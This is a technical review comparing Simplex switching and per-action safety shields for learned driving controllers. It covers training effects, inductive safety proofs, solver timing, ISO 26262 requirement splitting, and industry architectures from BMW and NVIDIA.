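Controllers that depend on a shield can finish faster while it works. With the explicit shield on, the controllers trained without a penalty finished in 327 steps on average, against 794 for those that had learned to respect the limits themselves. The faster group could fly close to the limit and rely on the shield to slow them down. In a car, the same habit would leave no safety margin if the sensors missed an obstacle or the shield's solver found no solution.

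### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues ran their own comparison of three types of correction. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, projection changes it to the nearest safe one, and masking lets the learner choose only from safe actions. If the replacement comes from a fail-safe controller, the mechanism works like an unlatched Simplex switch, and the survey lists Simplex-Drive under replacement.

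The tasks were balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that could move only in a vertical plane. Neither involved driving. All three methods used the same precomputed safe set, and the researchers repeated each experiment with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds. All three prevented every violation, while unprotected controllers still committed some after their training had settled. On the quadrotor, replacement had the highest average reward and intervened much less than projection.

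The researchers noticed that projection puts the system on the border of the safe set, where few safe actions remain for the next step. In the braking example at 51 m, the shield's first correction likewise uses up the last metre of spare distance. Braking at 6 m/s² instead would have increased the spare distance to about 2 m. Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the safe set, with a margin the software could learn.

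Tiny numerical errors on the border also made some of the optimisation problems unsolvable, so projection needed a fallback. The researchers advise against projection unless an engineer already has a suitable barrier function or predictive controller.

This is better evidence about training than about driving comfort. In the main experiments, the replacement was a safe action picked at random. For the car at 51 m, that could be any acceleration from −6 to −2 m/s², picked again every tenth of a second, which passengers would find hard to bear. A fail-safe controller combined with a penalty was also among the best methods and would suit a car better.

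Masking worked well for lists of actions, but the version for continuous commands requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range, which is a severe restriction. If the car's full range is −6 to +2 m/s², the centre is −2. At 51 m, the safe range runs from −6 to about −2, so the only part of it centred on −2 is practically a single command. The learned driver would have almost no choice, even though any harder braking would also be safe.

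### Which action gets the credit?

Besides crediting or penalising a rejected action, the training software can record the action that the car carried out. If the learned driver proposed +2 m/s² and the car braked at 6 m/s² instead, there are four options:

| Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|
| +2 m/s² | What the car earned by braking |
| +2 m/s² | The same, minus a penalty |
| −6 m/s² | What the car earned by braking |
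| Both actions, as two examples | With a penalty for +2, without one for −6 |

Training can go badly wrong when it records the action the car actually carried out, even though this seems the most accurate record. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking tests with explicit Simplex, PPO controllers trained this way never docked, and the mechanism overrode them in practically every step. On the pendulum, they failed after an average of 65 steps out of a possible 200 once the mechanism was off. Soft Actor-Critic did not have this problem on the pendulum. PPO is designed to learn from data produced by its own current behaviour, but the recorded data include the mechanism's commands. Hamilton and colleagues add that a controller taught to copy the mechanism near the boundary may never explore anything better.

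In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, recording the executed action helped the learner when the shield used projection but hurt it when the shield used replacement. A projected action is usually close to the proposed one, so the learner might well have chosen it, whereas a replacement can be very different. The result for replacement fits Phan and colleagues' pendulum test, in which learning from the baseline controller's commands also failed.

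Among the methods that kept a mechanism on during training, the penalty worked best in both studies. In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, protected learners given a simple constant penalty earned more reward on average than unprotected ones. Krasowski and colleagues warn that the penalty may need careful tuning in other tasks, because a learner could find a way to avoid it without doing what the engineer wants.

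Hamilton and colleagues found that the most consistently successful method was to train without any safety mechanism and penalise each violation. A car can be trained this way only in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. If the controller has to train on a real vehicle, they recommend leaving the mechanism on and penalising each intervention.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a greater benefit from training with a shield. Its controllers choose a command and how long to wait before the next, aiming to communicate less often. When the researchers removed the shield and its penalty, the controllers had to update more often. The average interval between commands fell from 0.385 to 0.266 s for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 s for a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 s for a quadrotor. The cart and the quadrotor also strayed much further from their targets. Because the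 researchers removed the shield and the penalty together, the test doesn't show which mattered more.

The paper treats the shield as a permanent guarantee of minimum safety that the controller can exploit, so some dependence is intended. The controller can come to depend on it heavily. When the researchers fixed the waiting time on the pendulum and let the controller learn only the commands, the shield overrode it in 80.6% of steps.

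## What has to be proved for each design?

A proof can cover every state and every command, including those that nobody thought to try in a driving test, as long as its assumptions hold.

The safety proofs for both designs use induction over control periods. An engineer shows that the car starts in a safe set, and that a car in the set at the start of a period is still there at the end, whatever the learned driver proposes. The car then never leaves the set. The table lists what each step requires:

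| Step of the proof | Simplex switching | Per-action shield |
|---|---|---|
| The car starts in the safe set | The learned driver gets control only there | The same |
| A safe command exists | The baseline controller keeps the car in its recoverable set | In every state of the set, the brakes and steering can satisfy the shield's condition |
| The mechanism chooses a safe command | The trigger fires early enough, also for the first command after a return | The solver or lookup table gives a correct answer |
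| The command arrives in time | The monitor and switch meet their deadline | The worst-case computing time fits into the control period |
| The car is still in the set afterwards | The models of the car, sensors and traffic hold | The same, and the condition allows for commands held for a whole period |

### The Simplex proof and its return rule

For Simplex, the induction step is the argument that justifies the forward switch. If a command passes the test, it leaves the car in the recoverable set, and if it fails, the baseline controller keeps the car there. Damare and colleagues prove their safety theorem this way.

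Each step can fail in the braking example. If the system starts at 20 m/s with a gap of only 45 m, the first step fails, and on a poor road the car hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. If the road allows only 3 m/s² of braking, the baseline controller needs 66.7 m instead of 50 m and can't keep the car in the set. If the switch takes effect one period late, the car carries out a command that the monitor has rejected, and a car with almost no distance to spare is then about 3 m short.

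The rule for returning control to the learned controller also needs care. Damare and colleagues chose theirs by a rule of thumb because they consider it irrelevant to safety. It returns control when *h* ≥ *mη*|d*h*/d*t*|, where *h* is the barrier certificate, *η* the control period and *m* a number of periods greater than one. But in their written switching logic, the monitor applies only this rule, and not the forward test, in the period when it returns control.

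Suppose *m* is 2 and the car is braking at 6 m/s² from 20 m/s. The spare distance is growing at 10 m/s, so the rule returns control once the car has 2 m to spare. If the learned driver then accelerates at 2 m/s², it uses up 3 m in the first period, and the car is no longer recoverable. To prevent this, the monitor should also apply the forward test to the first command after a return. With that addition, the choice of return rule doesn't affect safety.

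### When the monitor cannot test each command

*SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, allows learned drivers to issue commands more often than the monitor runs. Its monitor can't test individual commands, so it computes every state the robot could reach within two monitor periods under any commands. It switches unless all these states are in the safe set.

One of the two periods covers the time until the next check. The other gives the baseline controller time to take over, since it may run only once per period. The induction therefore needs a stronger claim while the learned driver is in control, namely that every state the robot could reach within one period is in the safe set.

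For the braking car, the worst command is full acceleration. With a monitor period of 0.1 s and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², the car could cover 4.04 m in two periods and would then need 52.0 m to stop. The monitor therefore switches at 56.1 m even if the learned driver is already braking, about three metres earlier than a monitor that tests each command.

Here the return rule is part of the proof. The learned driver may regain control only in states from which no command could take the robot out of the safe set within two periods. *SOTER* also requires that the baseline controller eventually bring the robot to such states. The safety theorem holds without this requirement, but the learned driver might then never regain control.

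### The shield proof

Hobbs and colleagues give two conditions for an optimising shield. Any command that satisfies the shield's inequalities must keep the system in the safe set, and every state in the set must allow such a command within the actuators' limits. In the induction step, the car is in the set, so a permitted command exists. The solver finds one in time, the car carries it out, and the car is still in the set.

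The last step can fail because the shield holds each command for a whole period. Even *γ* = 10, the approximate upper limit for the braking car, is slightly too high. At 20 m/s and a gap of 53 m, the barrier condition allows an acceleration of 2 m/s². A tenth of a second later the gap is 50.99 m, but the car needs 51.005 m, so it has left the safe set by 1.5 cm.

A margin can cover this error. *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (2026) suggests a general margin equal to the product of the fastest rate at which the state can change, the control period, and the steepest slope of the barrier function. For the braking car at speeds up to 20 m/s, this is about 10.6 m. An engineer who calculates the error for this particular car needs only a few centimetres, but has to repeat the calculation for every new model.

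Slow actuators can invalidate an earlier step. Suppose the brakes can change the acceleration by only 2 m/s² per period. At 53 m the shield passes the command of +2 m/s². One period later the condition requires about 4 m/s² of braking, but the brakes can only bring the acceleration down to zero, so no permitted command exists. The engineer must therefore account for the brake delay in the safe set, not just check that the problem has a solution in the current period.

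A discrete shield replaces the solver with a table of permitted actions. The program that computes the table may be complicated, but the table is easier to check. A second program can go through every state and permitted action and confirm that every possible next state is in the table and has a permitted action. This takes very little time for a game of 602 states, like the one for the hot-water tank.

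### A correct answer within the deadline

Most solvers stop when their answer is accurate enough, so the number of steps isn't known in advance. If a solver stops without an answer, it may also be unclear whether it failed or no safe command exists. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) solves both problems for shields with a single safety condition and separate limits on each actuator.

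Suppose an electric car can brake by up to 2 m/s² with its motor and up to 4 m/s² with its friction brakes. The learned driver has proposed no braking, but the shield requires 5 m/s² in total. To check whether any command can meet this requirement, the program calculates the total with each actuator at its most helpful limit, here maximum braking. That total is 6 m/s², so 5 m/s² is possible. If the shield required 7 m/s², the same check would show that no command could meet the requirement.

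To find the nearest permitted command, the program first divides the braking equally between the motor and the friction brakes, 2.5 m/s² each. The motor can't deliver that much, so the program fixes it at 2 m/s² and gives the remaining 3 m/s² to the friction brakes. An actuator that has reached its limit never has to be released, so with *n* actuators the program needs at most *n* passes. If the learned driver's proposal is beyond the actuators' limits, a variant of the method needs at most 2*n* steps.

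Rounding errors can still make a command appear to just satisfy the condition when it falls slightly short. Autenrieb and colleagues therefore check each result separately with interval arithmetic, which gives guaranteed bounds instead of a single rounded number. The check either verifies a command, proves that no command satisfies the condition, or leaves the case unresolved. In the last two cases, the shield still needs its backup controller.

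Autenrieb and colleagues note that a limit on the number of passes isn't a limit in microseconds. The time also depends on the compiled program and the chip. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-case execution time of 28.04 microseconds for a filter on an electric motor drive, where 150 were available. It also offers a faster version that uses a learned approximation, but the formal guarantee covers only the exact version. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the solver with a formula, because general-purpose solvers can be too slow at very high control rates.

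A Simplex monitor that simulates a manoeuvre can take longer to run than a shield with an explicit safe set, as it did in the spacecraft tests, so the deadline isn't always easier to meet with Simplex.

### Assumptions that both proofs share

Both proofs concern a model of the car. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real system deviates from it significantly. To account for this, the engineer can add a bounded disturbance to the model and require safety for every value within the bounds. A Simplex monitor can check this requirement with reachable sets. A shield whose condition is linear in the disturbance only needs to check the extreme values.

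Suppose wind and slopes can change the braking car's acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² either way. Then only 3.5 m/s² of the assumed 4 m/s² of braking is certain, and under either design the car needs 57.1 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 50 m.

The proofs also take the measured state as given. *SOTER*, for example, assumes trusted sensors and software that report the robot's state within known bounds. Hobbs and colleagues describe dividing the proof by component, where each component guarantees something about its output as long as its inputs meet stated assumptions. The distance sensor might guarantee an error below 1 m, and the proof for the monitor would take that bound as an assumption.

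An engineer also has to state how hard other cars may brake and where pedestrians may walk, and neither design reduces the number of these assumptions. I expect them, rather than the induction, to cause most of the disagreement about whether a proof applies to a public road.

### What may change when the learned driver is retrained

Neither inductive proof depends on how the learned driver reasons, so with two exceptions, engineers can retrain or replace the driver without repeating the safety proof.

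*SOTER* requires engineers to know every command that the learned driver could issue. If a new version of the driver can accelerate at 4 m/s² instead of 2, the braking car's monitor should switch at 58.2 m, because the old threshold of 56.1 m is too late. The old threshold would remain safe if trusted software limited every command to the original range.

The other concerns shared perception. If the monitor gets its obstacle distances from the same network that drives the car, retraining that network may change the errors in those distances. Nesti and colleagues avoided this on their rover by giving the monitor only distances from a laser scanner and sending the camera images to the untrusted side.

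### Black-Box Simplex

Verifying the baseline controller can be the hardest part of a Simplex proof. There is a standard method when the equations of motion and the safety limits are linear, but no direct one when they aren't. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) does not require the baseline controller to be verified, so it may be a neural network and may be wrong.

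The monitor always stores a sequence of commands that it has shown to be permanently safe, meaning that the vehicle stays within its limits if it carries out the commands in order and then repeats the last one forever. In each period, the learned driver proposes one command, and the baseline controller adds further commands meant to bring the vehicle to safety. The monitor checks the whole sequence. If the sequence is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one, and the vehicle receives the learned driver's command. Otherwise, the vehicle receives the next command from the stored sequence.

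The braking car is travelling at 20 m/s with 53.1 m in which to stop. The learned driver proposes +2 m/s², and the baseline controller adds braking at 4 m/s² until the car stops. This sequence needs 53.0 m, so the monitor stores it and passes the +2. In the next period the learned driver proposes +2 again, but a fault makes the baseline controller add only gentle braking. The monitor rejects the new sequence and starts the stored braking, which stops the car on the poor road with less than 10 cm to spare.

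The induction is now about the stored sequence. The sequence is safe at the start, and the rest of it is still safe after the vehicle carries out the first command. The monitor replaces it only with another sequence that has passed the check, so the vehicle stays safe whatever either controller produces. The proof fails if there is no safe sequence at the start, if the model used in the check is wrong, or if the last command isn't safe to repeat for ever. Holding the brakes after stopping in a motorway lane may not be safe for ever, and Mehmood and colleagues suggest steering to the side of the road first.

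A monitor that rejected everything would satisfy this proof too. The paper therefore also proves that the learned driver keeps control throughout if it proposes only recoverable commands, the baseline controller finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence. A bad baseline controller thus reduces performance but not safety.

This design takes more computing time. Mehmood, Bak and colleagues acknowledge in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* that the monitor becomes more complex and has to check sequences quickly. If a check takes too long, the monitor abandons it and uses the stored sequence, so a slow check doesn't endanger the vehicle as long as the monitor abandons it on time. But the learned driver is then no longer in control.

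The computing time needed for the check depends on the system. For seven simulated robots with a control period of 0.3 s, the check took about 1.5 ms with sensor errors and 2 ms with disturbances to the motion. For simulated F-16s, a laptop could simulate one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. In the largest test, 15 aircraft crossed a circle 90,000 feet wide, with a new decision every two seconds. In that time, a single processor simulating all 15 in turn could simulate only about seven seconds of flight ahead, but each aircraft needed almost a minute to reach the middle. Real aircraft would need faster software or more processors.

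In simulation with three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other when only the neural networks for collision avoidance were in control. Black-Box Simplex used the same networks as its baseline controller and kept the aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required minimum of 1,500 feet.

Stored commands also don't react to errors, so the range of possible positions grows along the sequence, and a long manoeuvre needs more free space. A verified baseline controller that measures the state in every period can correct these errors.

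### Keeping the learned driver's software apart

All these proofs assume that the safety software runs as written. If the learned driver's program crashes the computer or uses up its memory, a correct monitor may never get to act. Nesti and colleagues create the two isolated partitions of their chip with a hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides it into separate virtual machines. Only the partition with the monitor and baseline controller can access the motors and the sensors that matter for safety. The hypervisor also divides the cache and memory bandwidth so that the learned driver can't slow the monitor down.

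On the pendulum, the control period was 4 ms and the monitor ran every 2 ms. In 10,000 measurements, sending the state to the network and getting a command back took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms. The slowest case was only 0.02 ms under the control period, and measurements can't rule out a slower one. A late command matters little for safety, because the monitor also checks whether a fresh command has arrived and switches to the baseline controller if not. The longest measured times for the steps on the safe side, including the monitor's calculation, add up to about 0.013 ms.

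The proof's weak point was that the monitor checked whether the pendulum was in the recoverable set now, not where the next command would take it. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting one step ahead. They left this out because time and computing resources were limited, their ellipse was much smaller than the true recoverable set, and no failure occurred in their experiments. They also sampled the edge of the ellipse in simulations with the model's parameters varied by 5% and found no unrecoverable state, which is reassuring but doesn't prove the missing induction step.

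The rover had a period of 100 ms, and all 3,000 measured cycles finished within it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one period. They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands over the internet connection. The monitor limited the rover's speed near walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision. As the researchers admit, this was hardly a real cyberattack, and it included no attempt to break through the hypervisor.

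The test also shows how a safety argument can again end up relying on an assumption about the learned driver. The researchers made the safety zones smaller at the sides than in front because the corridor was only about 2 m wide. They justified this partly by the network's top speed of 1 m/s, but the simulated attack raised that limit to 2 m/s. The rover stayed safe in that run, but the argument for the smaller side zones no longer applied.

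Isolation also has practical drawbacks. The rover's safe side needed two processor cores, and the engineers had to assign every sensor and port to one side or the other, which complicated testing. Both sides ran Linux because the sensor drivers required it, so the rover's safe side depended on a much larger operating system than the pendulum's safe side did. A shield could use the same separation and would need it for the same reason.

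## Which design have driving studies, standards and manufacturers found easier to certify?

No published study appears to have taken both designs through certification for the same car. BMW and NVIDIA have described systems that switch between controllers, and an industry working group rated a switching pattern the most suitable for highly automated driving. This is good evidence that switching can fit existing standards and approval procedures, but weak evidence that it is easier to certify than per-action shielding, because there is no comparable attempt with a shield.

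### A proof, a safety case and an approval

"Certified" can mean three things. In control theory, a certificate is a mathematical proof, such as one that the braking car always stops in time if the road allows braking at 4 m/s². A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a particular car is acceptably safe, and engineers usually write it to satisfy a standard. An approval is an authority's permission to sell the car or use it on public roads.

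A proof is neither sufficient nor necessary for the other two. The proof for the braking car assumes the 4 m/s² and the measured gap are correct, whereas the safety case has to support both with evidence such as brake tests on wet roads and records of sensor errors. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a car's electronics, does not strictly require formal verification and relies more on failure analysis and testing.

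Hobbs and colleagues use "certification" to mean the decision that a system conforms to the criteria for its class. They believe runtime assurance offers a "near-term certification path" for autonomous controllers because the learned driver no longer has to meet traditional standards that may not suit it. This argument applies to both Simplex and optimising shields.

### A review that favours Simplex

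In their 2026 paper, Jäger and colleagues compare four kinds of runtime assurance by the strength of the guarantee, the loss of performance, the computing cost and the effort of certification. Their main points are:

| Approach | Guarantee and performance | Computing cost | Certification effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier-function filter | Keeps the system safe unless the solver fails or is late; can chatter | Optimisation in every period | Finding a valid barrier function is an open problem for nonlinear systems with limited commands |
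| Blending | Hard to prove safe; may bring in the baseline controller early | Adjustable | High, because the weights must be safe in every state |
| Reachable sets computed while driving | A new proof in every period; accumulated overestimates cause early switches | High | Moves to run time |
| Simplex | Depends on how closely engineers can approximate the recoverable set | Low if they compute the set in advance | No separate rating |

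Jäger and colleagues conclude that Simplex suits systems with little computing power and tight deadlines. Their comparison with filters supports only limited conclusions about certification. They count having to find a barrier function as a drawback of filters, whereas they discuss finding a recoverable set for Simplex later in the review, as a technical problem. There they acknowledge that some of the stronger methods need complex verification pipelines, which also add to the certification effort. The comparison is qualitative and includes no record of working hours or assessors' objections. They use it to motivate the Simplex controller they built for a delivery robot.

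The two searches also overlap. In the braking example, the same function, *h* = *d* − *v*²/8, determines when a Simplex monitor switches and how far a shield limits the acceleration. More generally, a verified recoverable set already guarantees that a safe command exists in each of its states, which is a large part of what a shield needs. The shield still needs a trustworthy way of choosing that command, while Simplex needs a safe handover.

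### The argument for checking each action

A shield with one safety limit can be very easy to inspect. The braking car's shield needs only a one-line formula, which a reviewer can check by hand. The Simplex version needs a fuller safety case, which must show that the car behind can cope with sudden braking at 6 m/s², that the baseline controller can take over in a bend, and that the car behaves sensibly after it has stopped.

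This advantage shrinks once the shield has to steer and avoid several road users, because its safety case must then also cover a solver and a backup controller. An engineer who has to verify a backup controller anyway may prefer Simplex switching, which doesn't need the solver.

Some driving rules suit either design. Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of formal rules called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). RSS assumes that a car may accelerate during its reaction time before it brakes. For a stationary obstacle, its minimum-distance formula is the same as the monitor's in the braking example. At 20 m/s, with an acceleration of 2 m/s², the minimum distance is 53.0 m for a reaction time of 0.1 s and 81.5 m for a reaction time of one second. A monitor can use this distance as a trigger, or a shield can use it to limit each command.

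Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, extended their earlier work on RSS to designs in which one controller falls back on another. They developed a program logic, a system of rules for proving what a program guarantees, that lets an engineer prove a component safe under stated assumptions and then combine the proofs. For example, a plan to pull over might be proved safe only if the hard shoulder is free, and a second plan to stop in the lane could cover the case in which it is occupied. They applied the logic to a pull-over scenario and tested the resulting architecture experimentally. The method can be reused across switching designs, though an assessor would still need evidence for the assumptions.

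### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Engineers may split a requirement between sufficiently independent parts. For example, they can turn a level D requirement into two at level B, or keep one part at level D and develop the other under ordinary quality management.

Two level B requirements would be awkward, because the learned driver would have to meet one of them, and that is hard to show for a large neural network. It is more natural to give level D to the safety mechanism and make no safety claim for the learned driver. In the braking example, the gap sensor, monitor, baseline controller and switch would all have to reach level D under Simplex. With a shield, the gap sensor and the software that calculates the limit and selects the command would have to reach it. The standard permits either arrangement,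 so the practical question is whether a braking program or an optimiser is easier to develop to that level.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) works through an example at level B. Its safety mechanism is deliberately simple and ignores comfort, and every requirement in the mechanism inherits level B from the safety requirement it serves. Separate monitors check for extreme weather and failed components. If they detect either, the driver takes over or the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop.

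ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken chip in a brake controller. But a learned driver can work exactly as its developers intended and still make a dangerous choice. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, such as a working camera system that fails to recognise a grey trailer against a grey sky. Neither simplex switching nor per-action shielding removes that hazard if its own sensors also miss the trailer.

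ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and UL 4600 covers what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address, but neither ranks Simplex against shields. ASTM F3269, an aviation standard, is more relevant because it describes how to bound the behaviour of a complex function with runtime assurance. Its reference design has a safety monitor and a switch to recovery functions, which makes it much closer to Simplex than to an optimising shield. Simplex therefore has a published pattern to follow, although that pattern was written for aircraft.

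### Doer, checker and fallback

The Autonomous, an industry community that TTTech Auto started in 2019, set up a working group to compare architectures for highly automated driving. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* (2024) outlines the group's first report, from late 2023. The group assessed designs on availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and the kind of safety that ISO 21448 covers. The designs it judged most suitable combined a doer, a checker and a fallback. The doer drives, the checker tests its output, and the fallback takes over if the checker rejects that output.

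This is essentially a Simplex design whose baseline controller brings the car to a safe stop. According to Fraunhofer, the pattern makes it easier to split requirements under ISO 26262 while keeping the system available after a fault. This is the most direct support from an industry body for switching. However, the group did not rate certification effort, and it identified making the subsystems sufficiently independent as a key difficulty.

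*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) models four designs from the group's list for a level 4 motorway system, which drives without human supervision under defined conditions. Two are versions of doer, checker and fallback. The channel-wise version has one checker for both the doer and the fallback, while the layer-wise version has a separate checker for each. The third design, AD-EYE, has a supervisor that sets limits for the main driving channel and switches to a fallback if the channel exceeds them. The fourth has three complete driving channels and takes a vote among them.

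None of the four corrects individual commands, so the study can't be used to rank a shield against them. It does show how much a full-size switching system differs from the one in the research literature. Drago and colleagues call a component simple if it behaves deterministically and engineers can verify it completely. Only the voters and selectors, which decide which output reaches the car, meet this definition. The checkers and fallbacks count as complex, like the doer.

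The channel-wise design shows why. Its checker compares each planned trajectory with the checker's own model of the surroundings, so on a motorway it has to recognise vehicles, lanes and debris. The monitor in the braking example receives the correct gap as a single number and needs only one line of arithmetic. A proof of that arithmetic would cover a small part of the motorway checker's work.

The model gave the following results, with voting at a low rate of disagreement between correct channels:

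| Design | Safety over 35,000 hours | Average time before the system stops working | Chance that its final state is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | Highest | Second longest | Low, similar to voting |
| Channel-wise | Second highest by the end | Shortest | Second highest |
| AD-EYE | Lowest | Slightly longer than channel-wise | Highest |
| Voting | Starts high, then declines | Longest | Low |

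The channel-wise design responds to any single failure with an emergency action. The layer-wise design lets the car keep driving after some failures, which makes it more useful but exposes the car to a second failure. Over a very long time, this exposure outweighs the design's initial advantage because the model includes no repairs. A real operator would take a car with a failed fallback to a workshop, so the results for the first few thousand hours are probably more relevant than the final states.

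The researchers, two of whom work for TTTech Auto, base their assumed failure rates on preliminary estimates and on guidelines agreed with the working group. They assign every complex component 10⁻⁵ failures per hour (one in 100,000 hours) because no reference data exist for setting different rates. This rate describes computer faults better than a learned driver's mistakes. A learned driver that proposed a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours would fail at a hundred times the assumed rate.

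### How much independence is worth

The same figures show why independence matters in a safety case. Drago and colleagues assume in their main calculation that 87.5% of failures affect one component alone and the rest have a common cause, such as a shared software error. Two particular components then have about an 8 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of failing separately within the same hour, while common causes occur at about 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, some 16,000 times as often.

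Not all of these failures are dangerous. In the model, an assumed 30% of failed complex components produce wrong output and the rest produce none. If this proportion applies separately to the doer and the checker, a common cause makes both produce wrong output at most about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. Hobbs and colleagues cite a limit of 10⁻⁹ from commercial aviation, which is more than a hundred times stricter. Another channel would not close this gap if it shared the same cause of failure.

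Drago and colleagues varied the independent share from 80% to 95% and found almost no effect on how often the cars ended in a safe state. This is consistent with the calculation, which covers only failures within a single hour. Their model has no repairs, so separate failures eventually accumulate anyway.

A shield that shares the learned driver's camera software has the same problem, so an assessor would have to check for shared sensors, software and power supplies under either design.

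When no channel has an acceptable plan, the modelled cars fall back on a manoeuvre stored in advance, which succeeds 85% of the time in the main calculation. Raising this figure to 95% helped the channel-wise design and AD-EYE most, because they use the stored manoeuvre more often. Engineers working on these designs might gain more from improving the emergency stop than from improving the checker.

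*The Safety Shell* (2023) describes an architecture that tries to avoid unnecessary stops by combining several driving channels, so that another can continue the journey. With two channels, it remained available more often than the other two-channel designs in hazardous scenarios, and it remained available throughout the false-alarm test. The paper proposes combining systems that each need a supervising driver into one that does not. This would be commercially attractive, but the safety case would depend heavily on showing that the combined systems fail in different situations. The design still needs a capable fallback.

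### Measuring a checker's mistakes

If a checker is too complex for a complete proof, the safety case needs evidence of how often it is wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats the checker as a binary classifier that chooses between "allow" and "intervene". The correct answer is "intervene" if and only if following the proposal would violate a safety condition that the engineers specified beforehand.

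High accuracy means little for a checker because dangerous proposals are rare. Suppose a checker makes ten decisions a second, and one in 100,000 should be "intervene". In 278 hours it makes ten million decisions, 100 of which involve real danger. If it catches 99% of those and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the others, it misses one danger and raises about 10,000 false alarms, or one every 100 seconds on average. Its decisions are 99.9% correct, but only about 1% of its interventions are necessary.

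Engineers also need many dangerous cases to show that the checker rarely misses one. To claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them, they need about 300 independent cases without a miss. Ten decisions during the same near-collision don't count as ten cases because they aren't independent.

It is also difficult to establish when a monitor should have intervened, because after an intervention nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The paper cites researchers who record simulated runs of the controller and then replay them with the monitor enabled, since an intervention can change or prevent the accident they want to study. On real roads, evaluators in the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a large American trial of connected-vehicle warnings, used synchronised video and vehicle data to distinguish valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and correct decisions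 not to alert.

This way of testing suits Simplex. Engineers can check the monitor's yes-or-no decisions and, in a separate test, whether the baseline controller stops the car in the required distance. For a shield, they need a second measure to check the size of each correction. At 20 m/s and a gap of 51 m, the braking car's shield has to reduce an acceleration of +2 m/s² to about −2 m/s². A faulty shield that reduced it only to −1 m/s² would intervene when it should, but the car would no longer be recoverable.

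### BMW's switch to a fallback trajectory

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the architecture of BMW's Personal Pilot L3 and notes its strong resemblance to doer, checker and fallback. Personal Pilot is a level 3 system, so the driver may look away from the road but must take over when prompted. A Comfort Channel plans ordinary driving and takes account of safety limits calculated from all the sensors together. The system also calculates a separate limit from each sensor channel. If the car's current state violates two or more of these limits, the system switches to a safe fallback trajectory.

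Requiring two violations protects the car against a fault in one sensor channel. Suppose each of three channels has, at a given moment, a 0.1% chance of reporting a false danger and a 1% chance of missing a real one. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two raise the same false alarm is about three in a million, and the chance that at least two miss a real danger is about three in 10,000. The real probabilities would be higher if fog affected two sensors at once.

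By this description, BMW's system switches rather than correcting individual commands. It checks the current state, so its limits would need a margin for what the car can do before the next check to give the kind of guarantee discussed earlier. The architecture does not require the Comfort Channel to be a learned driver, so BMW's choice is evidence that a manufacturer can build a switching mechanism for a level 3 car, but not that the mechanism would satisfy an assessor if a large neural network were driving.

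Approval rules give manufacturers a reason to include some kind of switch. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. A shield could keep correcting the learned controller in the meantime, but the car would still need a controller capable of that manoeuvre. Once a manufacturer has developed one, using it as the baseline controller in a Simplex design takes less additional work.

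Engineers have also applied formal methods to this kind of switching. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) examines a BMW design that was already in road tests. The design has two channels that can each drive the car, with one normal mode and three fallback modes. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) covers a vehicle control system with a primary part, a backup and four modes. Its designers did not duplicate every component, so they needed arbitration logic to select a mode based on which unit had failed.

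Model checking suits such logic because a computer can explore every combination of states. Four modes allow only 12 changes from one mode to another. The control units also have states, so the total grows quickly (ten units with three states each have 59,049 combinations), but it remains finite. An optimising shield chooses from a continuous range of commands, so it needs a different kind of proof. However, both studies concern failed components. They can show that the right channel takes over after a fault, but a Simplex proof must also show that it does so early enough to avoid a collision.

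### NVIDIA's two driving systems in the Mercedes-Benz CLA

The Mercedes-Benz CLA is the clearest production example of a large learned driver running alongside a conventional system. Its software, NVIDIA DRIVE AV, includes an end-to-end model that turns camera images directly into driving actions. NVIDIA says this model does the core driving, while a parallel "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. A classical stack uses separate programs for tasks such as recognising objects and planning a path.

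In a January 2026 speech transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a "policy and safety evaluator" lets the learned model, Alpamayo, drive if the evaluator is confident that Alpamayo can handle the situation safely. Otherwise, control "goes back to the classical AV stack". By this account, the system switches between controllers rather than correcting individual commands. The company's own description does not specify how the evaluator measures confidence or when Alpamayo gets control back.

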